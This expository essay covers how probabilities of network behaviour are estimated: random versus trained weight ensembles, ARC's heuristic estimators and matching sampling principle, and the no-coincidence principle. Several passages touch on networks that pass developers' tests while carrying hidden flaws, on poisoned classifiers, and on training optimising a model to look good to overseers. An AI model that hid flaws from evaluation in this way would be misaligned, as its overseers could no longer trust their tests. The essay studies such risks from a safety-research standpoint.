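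How training affects the inference depends on the kind of training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) mentions a simple procedure called Guess & Check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network does well on the training examples. The result is still a random draw, so premise 1 is true. But the engineer now knows something more specific, that the network fits the data. If accurate estimates are less common among random networks that fit the data than among random networks in general, Pollock's subproperty defeat removes the support for the conclusion. Ordinary training instead changes the weights step by step after the initial draw, so the finished weights are not a draw from the original distribution and premise 1 is false.

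By Pollock's rule of nonclassical direct inference, learning an irrelevant fact about a network, such as that someone drew its weights on a Tuesday, should leave the 99% unchanged. Learning that the network was trained defeats the inference only if there is some reason to think that training matters for the property in question, and the toy network provides one. With 100 hidden units, the mean output is within 1.2 of 0 in about 99.7% of random networks. If training rewards large outputs and makes all 100 outgoing weights $v_j$ positive without changing their sizes, the mean output becomes about 2.5, more than six standard deviations from 0. Each weight still looks ordinary by itself, but random draws would make all 100 positive only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

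Even so, the cumulant method would get this network right, because it is exact for one hidden layer whatever the weights are. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a slightly harder case in which the method is expected to fail. The network has one very wide hidden layer and applies another nonlinear function to the output, and the outgoing weights can take any values, including trained ones. The method leaves out the higher cumulants, which are small enough to ignore in random networks but may be the largest ones when the outgoing weights are specially chosen.

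An experiment by Wu and colleagues also provides some weak evidence. They used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their estimates are reliably accurate only for random networks, and the imitating network stops being random as it learns.

Hanin, however, thinks it reasonable to expect some coarse properties of trained networks to resemble those of random ones. He compares this to physics, where the gaps between the eigenvalues of large random matrices match the spectra of heavy atoms surprisingly well, even though a heavy atom is nothing like a random matrix. In some very wide networks, training also provably changes each weight only slightly. So learning that a network was trained may defeat an inference about its rarest outputs without defeating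 one about its typical hidden values.

### Ensembles of trained networks

If the random-weight ensemble is the wrong one for a trained network, an obvious replacement is the ensemble of networks that the same training procedure could have produced. The procedure uses random numbers to set the starting weights and choose the examples at each step, so different seeds lead to different networks. The trained network did come from this procedure with a random seed.

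ARC uses this ensemble in one version of its *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture about how accurate estimates made without sampling can be. That version averages the error over training seeds. Changing the ensemble can matter a lot. In ARC's example, a training program might search through many random networks and keep one whose mean output is, by luck, much larger than one would expect from its structure. Such a network is ordinary for that program, though it would be very rare among random draws.

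It is hard to find out what is true of most trained networks, because each one has to be trained separately. For small networks this is feasible. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each of several designs to see how similar they were to the networks Guess & Check would find, which are the random networks that happen to fit the training data. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method for adjusting weights a little at a time.)

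In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. They stopped training each network when it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 other images. They treated two networks as the same if all 100 answers agreed. There are $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, or about $10^{30}$.

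Guess & Check would never finish on this task, so they approximated its results with a Gaussian process and drew a million samples from that. The two ensembles turned out to be very similar:

| | Trained from random starts | Random networks that fit the data (approximated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 100 images | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share with answers that also occur in the other ensemble | 97.70% | 99.96% |

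In both ensembles, the same few dozen sets of answers accounted for 90% of the networks. A set's frequencies in the two ensembles usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close when the average set has a probability of $10^{-30}$. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the design of the network is the main reason that training finds functions that generalize well, and that the training method makes a smaller difference.

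A toy example shows why fitting the data can determine so much about a network. With one hidden unit, the input 1 gives an output very close to 2 only if w is positive and vw is about 2. All the random-weight networks that meet this requirement therefore compute nearly the same function, and each has a mean output of about 0.80, like the network with weights 2 and 1. With 100 hidden units, requiring an output very close to 2 for the input 1 fixes the outputs for positive inputs only. The mean output is still 0.80 on average, but it varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 0.28, because the data don't constrain the outputs for negative inputs.

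That is also the main reason for caution about the experiment with digits. Answers to 100 typical images reveal little about rare or unusual inputs, which the training data may constrain much less. A million networks are also too few to detect a type that turns up once in a billion runs. And the match depends on how one describes training. When Mingard and colleagues replaced the real training runs with a theoretical approximation that assumes infinite width and infinitely small steps, the sets of answers it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the real runs.

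### How rare trained behavior is among random networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate how large a share of random weights would behave like a given trained network. They studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They counted another set of weights as similar if its predictions for the next token differed from the model's by less than 0.01 on a standard measure of divergence, averaged over about 11,000 tokens of text. Roughly, this means that it gives the model's likely tokens probabilities that are about 1% lower on average. The estimated share is

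$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}.$$

If we divide this evenly among the 31 million weights, each weight would have to land in a range with a probability of about one in 400 billion.

To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the predictions have changed too much. They repeat this for many directions and calculate the size of the region from the distances. Simple averaging usually gives an answer millions of orders of magnitude too low, because most of the volume lies along a few rare directions in which the weights can change a lot with little effect. They reduce this error by favouring the flatter directions, using information that training programs already store, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

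The method also leaves out weights if the behavior changes too much along the straight line to them from the trained weights. In the toy network, the weights 2 and 1 compute the same function as the weights 1 and 2. Halfway between them, both weights are 1.5 and the outputs for positive inputs are 12.5% higher. With a strict enough limit on the change, the method would leave out the second pair.

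Even if the exponent is much too large, the result is a problem for any argument that uses only the proportion of random networks with some property. Suppose a theorem had exceptions in just one random network in $10^{1{,}000}$. The networks that behave like Pythia 31M would together make up a far smaller share than that, so all of them could be exceptions. Counting alone could show that at least 99% of them have the property only if exceptions were at most a hundredth as common as these networks. Wu and colleagues' theorem is nowhere near this strong, and they don't claim that it covers trained networks.

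Rarity among random networks can still be informative when it differs between two trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit the same examples but do badly on certain other images. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region of weight space, as one would expect if, among random networks that fit the data, fewer generalize badly than well. An engineer who knew only that a network fits its training data could therefore reasonably expect it not to be poisoned, but would have little basis for that expectation if someone had a motive to poison it.

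Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training produces networks in exact proportion to how often they occur among random networks that fit the data. They find it more plausible that this proportion holds between large regions of weights, while the training method determines where the weights end up within a region.

### What makes a distribution the right one

We can also look for a suitable distribution in the weights themselves. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an ARC staff member speaks only for himself, suggests that a very unusual set of weights may be a typical draw from some other distribution. For example, the toy network with 100 positive outgoing weights is extremely unusual if the signs are random. If we add one short sentence to the description, saying that every outgoing weight is positive, and draw only the sizes at random, the expected mean output is 2.5 with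 a standard deviation of 0.3, and the network is typical.

The suggestion draws on an idea from computer science called *sophistication*. Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits has 0 in every second place and digits that look random everywhere else. Listing all the digits would describe it, but a shorter description uses a very short program to specify the set of all strings with 0 in every second place, then 500 digits to identify this string within the set. The string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set capturing the string's structure and leaving only details that look random.

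This rules out two unhelpful choices of distribution. The set of all strings is easy to specify but misses the pattern. A set that contains only this string captures everything, but its program must also include the random digits. For networks, the second choice would mean using a reference property that only one network has, which would make every proportion 0 or 1.

It is far from clear that this can work for trained networks. The ARC researcher calls his thoughts on the subject "half-baked" and says that nobody there fully understands even one non-trivial problem of this kind. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning method and a random seed are a complete and very short description of its weights. But computing the weights from this description means repeating the whole training, so the description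 is little help in predicting what the network will do. He thinks a useful account might need a series of longer descriptions that take less time to run.

The details of a network's weights can also look random without being random. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, an examiner might find no further pattern and wrongly treat the network as typical. ARC's answer is to follow the network through training and record any structure as it appears, instead of searching for it in the finished weights.

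A network's history is probably the best guide to the right distribution, as it is for the cubes from Ismael's factory. The procedure that produced a network determines which other networks it could have produced and how often. Someone who prefers another distribution because it gives a more convenient answer is wrong about the procedure.

But we can describe the procedure in more or less detail, and the details may change the probability. Suppose that 1% of training seeds produce a network with a hidden flaw, and that flawed networks always outscore sound ones on the developer's final test. If the developer trains one network and releases it, the probability of a flaw is 1%. If the developer trains 100 networks and releases the one with the best score, the probability is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. In the second case, "came from this training program" and "was the best of 100 from this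 training program" are both true of the released network, but its users should rely only on the probability based on the narrower description.

Developers cannot train the largest models hundreds of times to measure such proportions. There may be only one full run of a given procedure, and so only one network. The frequency of the flaw is then 0 or 1, as with the destroyed coin, so a figure of 1% would have to be a proportion of the training runs that could have happened.

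## Heuristic estimates made without sampling

A developer who can do only one full training run can still try to calculate, from the weights of the resulting network, how often it will misbehave. Cumulant propagation does this for networks with random weights. Mathematicians reason in a similar way about questions they can't settle by proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could evaluate such reasoning.

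Their first example is the twin prime conjecture. A random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, but if we provisionally treat the two events as independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get $1/(\ln N)^2$. This implies about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs below N. That number grows without limit as N grows, which supports the conjecture that there are infinitely many such pairs.

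The step in the middle is an instance of a default that Christiano and colleagues call the *presumption of independence*. For two quantities X and Y, one assumes that

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

unless an argument shows that they are correlated. Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the expected value, or average, of X. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the probability of the event.

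Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the formula predicts about one pair of twin primes, and there are four. It can also be wrong because nobody has noticed a connection between the two events. The same reasoning about x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the probabilities in these arguments reflect only uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate.

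For twin primes too, mathematicians have found several connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime. If x is a prime above 3, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its probability of being prime. But x + 2 is then indivisible by 3 only half the time instead of two thirds of the time, which lowers the probability by a quarter. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Without a proof, nobody can rule out another connection that would change the estimate completely.

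### What an estimator has to do

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A *heuristic estimator* would take a formula for a quantity Y and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and always return a best guess, written $G(Y\mid\Pi)$. It would not look for arguments itself. It would take a set of arguments because a later one may undermine an earlier one, whereas a single valid proof is enough to establish a statement.

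Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate.
- If someone has proved that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate from falling below 0.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
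- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

They know of no estimator with all six, and the fourth and sixth are not yet precise enough to test. Simple candidates fail. For example, suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds, and nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no quantities, A and B. The estimator then gives 1/2 to "A and B" and to each of the other three combinations. Exactly one of the four must be true, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

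Christiano and colleagues don't require every argument to improve the estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows why with an example, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of the sum is 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, and learning this raises the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so this correct calculation makes the estimate slightly worse.

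### Where deduction and sampling part

Suppose a program flags a network's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

ARC uses this example to show how many runs could be saved by understanding a network's structure. Finding such an event by running the network would take about $10^{18}$ runs, or more than two billion years at a million runs a day. Testing each condition separately takes about three million runs in total, though this would give only a rough estimate for each condition.

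The reduction in samples depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher, yet testing each condition separately would give the same results as if they were independent. ARC's example therefore assumes that someone has learned from the network's internals that the conditions are independent. Failing to find a connection between them would be much weaker support for an estimate of $10^{-18}$.

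Another of ARC's examples makes the difference from sampling clearer. A network takes n binary digits as input, so it has $2^n$ possible inputs. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Someone who treats the 100 inputs as a sample would estimate the average as 1. The heuristic estimator should instead return

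$$\frac{100\cdot1+(2^n-100)\cdot0}{2^n}=\frac{100}{2^n}.$$

For n = 20 this is about 0.0001. The estimator uses the 100 observed outputs, but without an argument connecting them to the others, it keeps the default for the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator may not return 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

The estimator is designed to ignore the results from the 100 inputs, even though, if those inputs were chosen at random, the bound for clean test runs implies with 95% confidence that at least 97% of all inputs give 1. ARC wants estimates based on why a network behaves as it does, because a network could behave well on every tested input and still behave badly on a rare untested one.

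In a similar example with no network, Mike Winer of ARC asks what fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately (so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three). Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The fraction is then (1 + S)/2, where S is the average of λ over all these numbers.

Of the first hundred numbers, 49 have an even number of prime factors (1 counts as even, since it has none). Someone who took these hundred to be representative would estimate the fraction as 0.49. A heuristic estimator that presumes +1 and −1 to be equally common, and the different values to be independent, starts from S = 0. The hundred values of λ add up to −2, so they only change the estimate of S to $-2/2^{30}$, and the estimate of the fraction is

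$$\frac12-\frac1{2^{30}}.$$

The estimate of 1/2 is likely to be far more accurate than one from 100 random numbers. If λ behaves like a series of independent coin tosses, the true fraction should differ from 1/2 by only about 0.000015, while the sampled estimate would typically be off by 0.05.

According to Winer, mathematicians have proved that the two signs are equally common in the long run, but not that the values are independent. They aren't strictly independent, because doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). For example, λ(3) determines λ(6). An estimator given this argument would have to account for it. The effect on the total is small here, but an argument of the same form shows that 2 and 3 are the only consecutive integers that are both prime.

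A heuristic estimator may still choose at random which numbers to check. It violates the rule only if it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

### What the number is an estimate of

The quantities estimated in these examples are well defined, though either estimate may be too high or too low. The $10^{-18}$ is an estimate of a proportion of inputs, and the prime-factor estimate is of a fraction that a computer could find by counting.

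It's less clear for a question with a yes-or-no answer. SHA-256 is a widely used program that turns data into 256 binary digits that look random. Is there a 256-digit input for which the output is all zeros? Christiano and colleagues presume that the output digits are unbiased and independent, and that different inputs give independent outputs. The probability that at least one input works is then

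$$1-(1-2^{-256})^{2^{256}}\approx1-\frac1e\approx0.63.$$

But either such an input exists or it doesn't, so the true value is 1 or 0. What is 0.63 a probability of?

Winer interprets a heuristic estimate as a subjective probability, the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. For example, the gambler might give the trillionth digit of pi a 50% probability of being even and see no correlation between that digit and the result of an election. This makes heuristic estimates a kind of credence, like the prices in a logical inductor. Christiano and colleagues took a similar view in 2024, describing the set of arguments as a state of knowledge and the estimate as what an observer with only that knowledge would expect.

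The estimate of $100/2^n$ is hard to interpret as a smart gambler's credence, because a smart gambler who had seen 100 random inputs all give 1 would bet heavily on the next one giving 1 too. For the estimate to be her credence, she would have to know only what the arguments establish and refuse to generalize from experience. Such a gambler can be described coherently, but she would lose money to ordinary gamblers. Christiano and colleagues had already said in 2022 that the estimates need not be calibrated, and in 2024 they changed their notation to stress that heuristic estimates differ from expected values.

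One could also read the estimate as an exact average over an ensemble. The *permanent* of a square grid of numbers is a good illustration. To calculate it, we choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for all possible choices. For the grid

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. This takes too long for large grids, but we can estimate it by presuming that the choices in different rows are independent. For this grid the estimate is half the product of the row totals, (3 × 7)/2 = 10.5. As the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* observes, an estimate made this way is also the average permanent of all the grids we could get by shuffling each row separately. Here there are four, with permanents of 10, 11, 11 and 10.

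On this reading, 0.63 is the share of all functions from 256 digits to 256 digits that produce the all-zeros output for some input. That share is an objective mathematical fact, but nobody picked SHA-256 at random from these functions. The estimate also depends on the choice of ensemble. If we shuffle the columns of the grid instead of the rows, the average permanent is 12, and neither ensemble is the right one because nobody shuffled the grid.

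One could read a heuristic estimate as a nomic probability, a proportion over physically possible computations of a similar kind. If "similar" means belonging to some finite set of functions, this is the same as the ensemble reading, because functions have the same properties in every possible world. If it means something like "a program of the sort that cryptographers write", the laws of physics don't seem to determine the proportion.

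A more specific obstacle is that Pollock's theory cannot represent how an argument changes an estimate. A heuristic estimator is meant to take into account observations such as that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But this is true of all such pairs, so it doesn't lead to a narrower reference property and can't change a nomic probability.

Pollock also presumes independence by default, but he defends this differently, arguing that it is reasonable because most cases come close to independence. If one subset contains 40% of ten million objects and another contains half of them, the overlap is within a tenth of a percentage point of 20% for nearly all such pairs. Christiano and colleagues argue only that, without information, there is no more reason to guess a positive correlation than a negative one. Pollock gives a more substantial reason, but it concerns all subsets, and almost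 none of those have a description shorter than a list of their members. The primes and the inputs on which a network fails both have short descriptions, so the count of all subsets is weak evidence about them.

On the most modest reading, the estimate is just an approximation, as 22/7 is to pi. There is then nothing random to explain, and we can judge the estimate by its error. This reading works well for the permanent and for the proportion of inputs that cause a catastrophe, although the error of a heuristic estimate, unlike that of 22/7, is usually unknown. It doesn't work for SHA-256, because 0.63 is a poor approximation to both 0 and 1. So for yes-or-no questions, the estimate probably has to be some kind of credence, even if no rational bettor would hold exactly that credence.

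### Errors that nobody could have predicted

Without agreement on what the number means, one can still ask what would make it a good estimate. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A rational person who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her credence should raise it today, and a heuristic estimator should treat future arguments in the same way. They call their first version of this requirement *iterated estimation*:

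$$G\big(G(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=G(Y\mid\Pi'),$$

where $\Pi'$ is some or all of the arguments in $\Pi$. In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 after the first digit. If we now ask the estimator what its estimate will be once it has seen the second digit, the answer should also be 90.5, because that digit could be anything from 0 to 9 and averages 4.5.

A related property, *error orthogonality*, requires that the error in the estimate of Y not be predictably correlated with the estimate of any other quantity X, if the estimate of X uses only arguments that the estimate of Y also used. Otherwise, the estimator should already have improved its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X.

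Both properties are appealing but hard to use. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by having the program detect questions about its own output and give the required answer, which would not improve its other estimates. Since both properties involve the estimator's estimates of its own output, they give little guidance on how it should estimate a simple sum or product.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version. They choose a distribution D of formulas, and call an estimator *X-accurate* if its error is uncorrelated with X over that distribution:

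$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim D}\big[(Y-G(Y\mid\Pi))\,X\big]=0.$$

Suppose each formula has the form $2c_1+3c_2$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The estimate $3c_2$ is right on average, but its error is $2c_1$, so it is not $c_1$-accurate. Adding $2c_1$ makes it exact. In general, linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that fits best, can make an estimate accurate for several quantities at once. Christiano and colleagues tested on two problems whether this is practical.

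The first was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean 0, given the covariance of each pair. For four variables the answer is

$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}+\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}+\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23},$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are more than 650 million terms. An argument might provide the total of some of these terms, and the estimator has to combine the totals from different arguments. To do this accurately it needs to know how many terms they share. Suppose one argument gives the total of the first two terms above and another the total of the last two. If the covariances are independent standard normal draws, regression gives each total a weight of 2/3. If the totals had no terms in common, each weight would be 1.

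For large n, a total over an enormous number of terms can be easy to calculate, but counting the terms that two totals share can be intractable. Christiano and colleagues proved that finding the right weights in every case is at least as hard as solving problems that computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve. They conjecture that other ways of making the estimate accurate are no easier. Approximate weights might be enough, but the obvious way to find them sometimes requires exponentially many samples.

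The other problem was the permanent, where the difficulty is not computing time. The estimate from row totals for the grid above was 10.5 and the one from column totals was 12. A third estimate uses only the total of all the numbers, and comes to 12.5. Regression over grids of independent standard normal numbers combines the three. For two-by-two grids the weights work out as

$$0.8\,(\text{row}+\text{column})-0.4\,(\text{total}).$$

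A second grid has a 10 in one corner and 0 everywhere else. Its row and column estimates are both 0 and the third is 12.5, so the combined estimate is −5. But a grid without negative numbers cannot have a negative permanent. For such grids, a more natural combination is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third. This gives 0 for the second grid, which is exactly right, and 10.08 for the first, where the true value is 10. However, this combination isn't accurate in the technical sense over any natural distribution of grids.

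Accuracy therefore rules out an estimate that seems sensible and favours one that seems absurd. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalise their principle, and left open whether there is a right one. The evidence from the permanent is partly a matter of taste, since it depends on finding one formula more natural than another. The result about pairs is harder to dismiss, because an estimator that nobody can run is useless even if its estimates are ideal.

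### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard, which is that an estimate made without sampling should be at least as good as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation of the network. In a first version, the principle says that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation no longer than roughly the list of weights, such that the estimator:

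- takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network;
- has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs;
- is *mechanistic*, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The last condition matters most, because without it plain sampling would be enough. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a fully mathematical statement. Winer's rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

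Suppose a network takes 100 binary digits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. ARC describes two kinds of structure that could be responsible, and a deductive estimator could account for either without sampling. Different parts of the network may reuse the same inputs and so become correlated, in which case an explanation can identify the correlation. Or perhaps only the first ten digits affect the output, which is 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to specify that the other 90 digits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself.

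The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling. If the estimator has time for just 512 of the combinations, it must guess the rest, and its error will be only somewhat smaller than that of 512 random runs.

This version of the principle has a loophole. The average output is a single number, so the "explanation" could consist of that number and the estimator could simply copy it. ARC closes the loophole by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. The estimator receives the explanation and a randomly chosen context, and has to estimate the average output for that context. It must match sampling on average over contexts:

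$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, π for the explanation and $M_\theta$ for the network. If the context has 100 binary digits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts, too many for the explanation to list the answer for each. The explanation therefore has to contain something that helps with all the contexts.

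In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling for several kinds of random problem, including the permanent of a grid whose entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. This is consistent with the earlier difficulties with permanents, because the new standard requires only a small average error over random grids, not a way to combine arbitrary arguments. For trained networks, ARC had only partial results.

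### Outrageous coincidences

The matching sampling principle would fail if a network could do something very surprising for no reason, since an explanation would then have nothing to describe. ARC's confidence that this doesn't happen comes from a general idea about mathematics. Gowers (2023) asked what probability judgments about mathematical statements can mean when their truth values are fixed. Part of his answer is the *no-coincidence principle*, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. He pairs it with a "no-miracles" principle. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that a coincidence is surprising on broadly probabilistic grounds, while a miracle conflicts with more general expectations about how the world works.

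If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s instead of 10%, it would be an outrageous coincidence. Nobody knows of any reason why 3s would be more common, so mathematicians expect that they aren't. A reason for such a pattern need not be a proof. For example, among the primes up to a given limit, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

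The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, simple programs that never give two inputs the same output. The circuits take 3n binary digits and return 3n digits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of that kind, and each would have a probability of $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output if the circuit behaved randomly. The probability that none of them does is therefore about

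$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For n = 20 this is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. Some circuits have the property anyway, and the reason can be obvious. For example, one circuit flips every digit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a reasonably short hint. For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no hint does. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe is false. With 99%, the program only has to distinguish circuits with some relevant structure from circuits without any, and doesn't have to decide whether the property holds. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much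 stronger versions of itself.

Neyman reports that ARC looked at small circuits picked at random from those that have the property, and could immediately see why they had it. This is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to recognize.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, finds the general principle dubious. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that such grids exist for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

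The presumption of independence actually points the other way. Two random rows of length 16 agree in exactly eight places with a probability of about 0.196. A grid of size 16 has 120 pairs of rows, and there are $2^{256}$ possible grids, so treating the pairs as independent gives an expected number of Hadamard matrices of

$$2^{256}\times0.196^{120}\approx2\times10^{-8}.$$

Yet Hadamard matrices of this size exist for a known reason. Arranging four copies of a smaller one in a square, with the signs of one copy reversed, produces a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. Nobody knows a similar reason that covers all multiples of 4, and finding more examples doesn't supply one. Nechita, in *New Hadamard matrices*, complains that a newly found matrix came with no explanation of how it was found, and that we learn almost nothing from a giant matrix by itself. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is committed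 to thinking that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

He also doubts that explanations are always about as simple as the facts they explain. The equation 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = $\pi^2/6$ is short, but he isn't convinced that the simplest reason for it is equally short. Nobody can check this, because there is no formal language for heuristic arguments in which to measure their length.

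Other critics object that most mathematical truths have no explanation beyond the calculation that confirms them. A randomly chosen program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no further reason why. Hilton accepts such cases and replies that the principle doesn't apply to them. Ten binary digits can specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too improbable to expect by luck among all the possibilities that are equally short to specify. The circuits meet this condition because ARC's standard design with n = 20 allows at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ different circuits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have a property with probability $10^{-455{,}000}$ by luck.

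Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This does not guarantee unexplained facts, because an unprovable statement can still have an explanation. In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, Aaronson notes that the unprovable sentence Gödel constructs for a given system has an easy argument in its favor, in which the heuristic step is to assume that the system is consistent.

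Matolcsi worries most about what networks learn from data. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American history, and no analysis of its weights could explain those events. ARC would have to accept some such facts as given. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a given fact about the data, its explanation of the model's behavior would be worthless for safety. In 2025 Matolcsi knew of no good way to decide which facts to accept.

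ARC's more recent position is that everything about a pure computation has an explanation, and that only the source of the inputs has to be observed. Winer says no one can deduce how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so this has to be measured. He considers sampling acceptable here because nothing has optimized the world's questions to look harmless, whereas training has optimized the network to look good to its developers. An estimate for a deployed model would then combine a sampled distribution of questions with a deduction about what the network does with them. ARC has so far spent very little time on how to combine the two.
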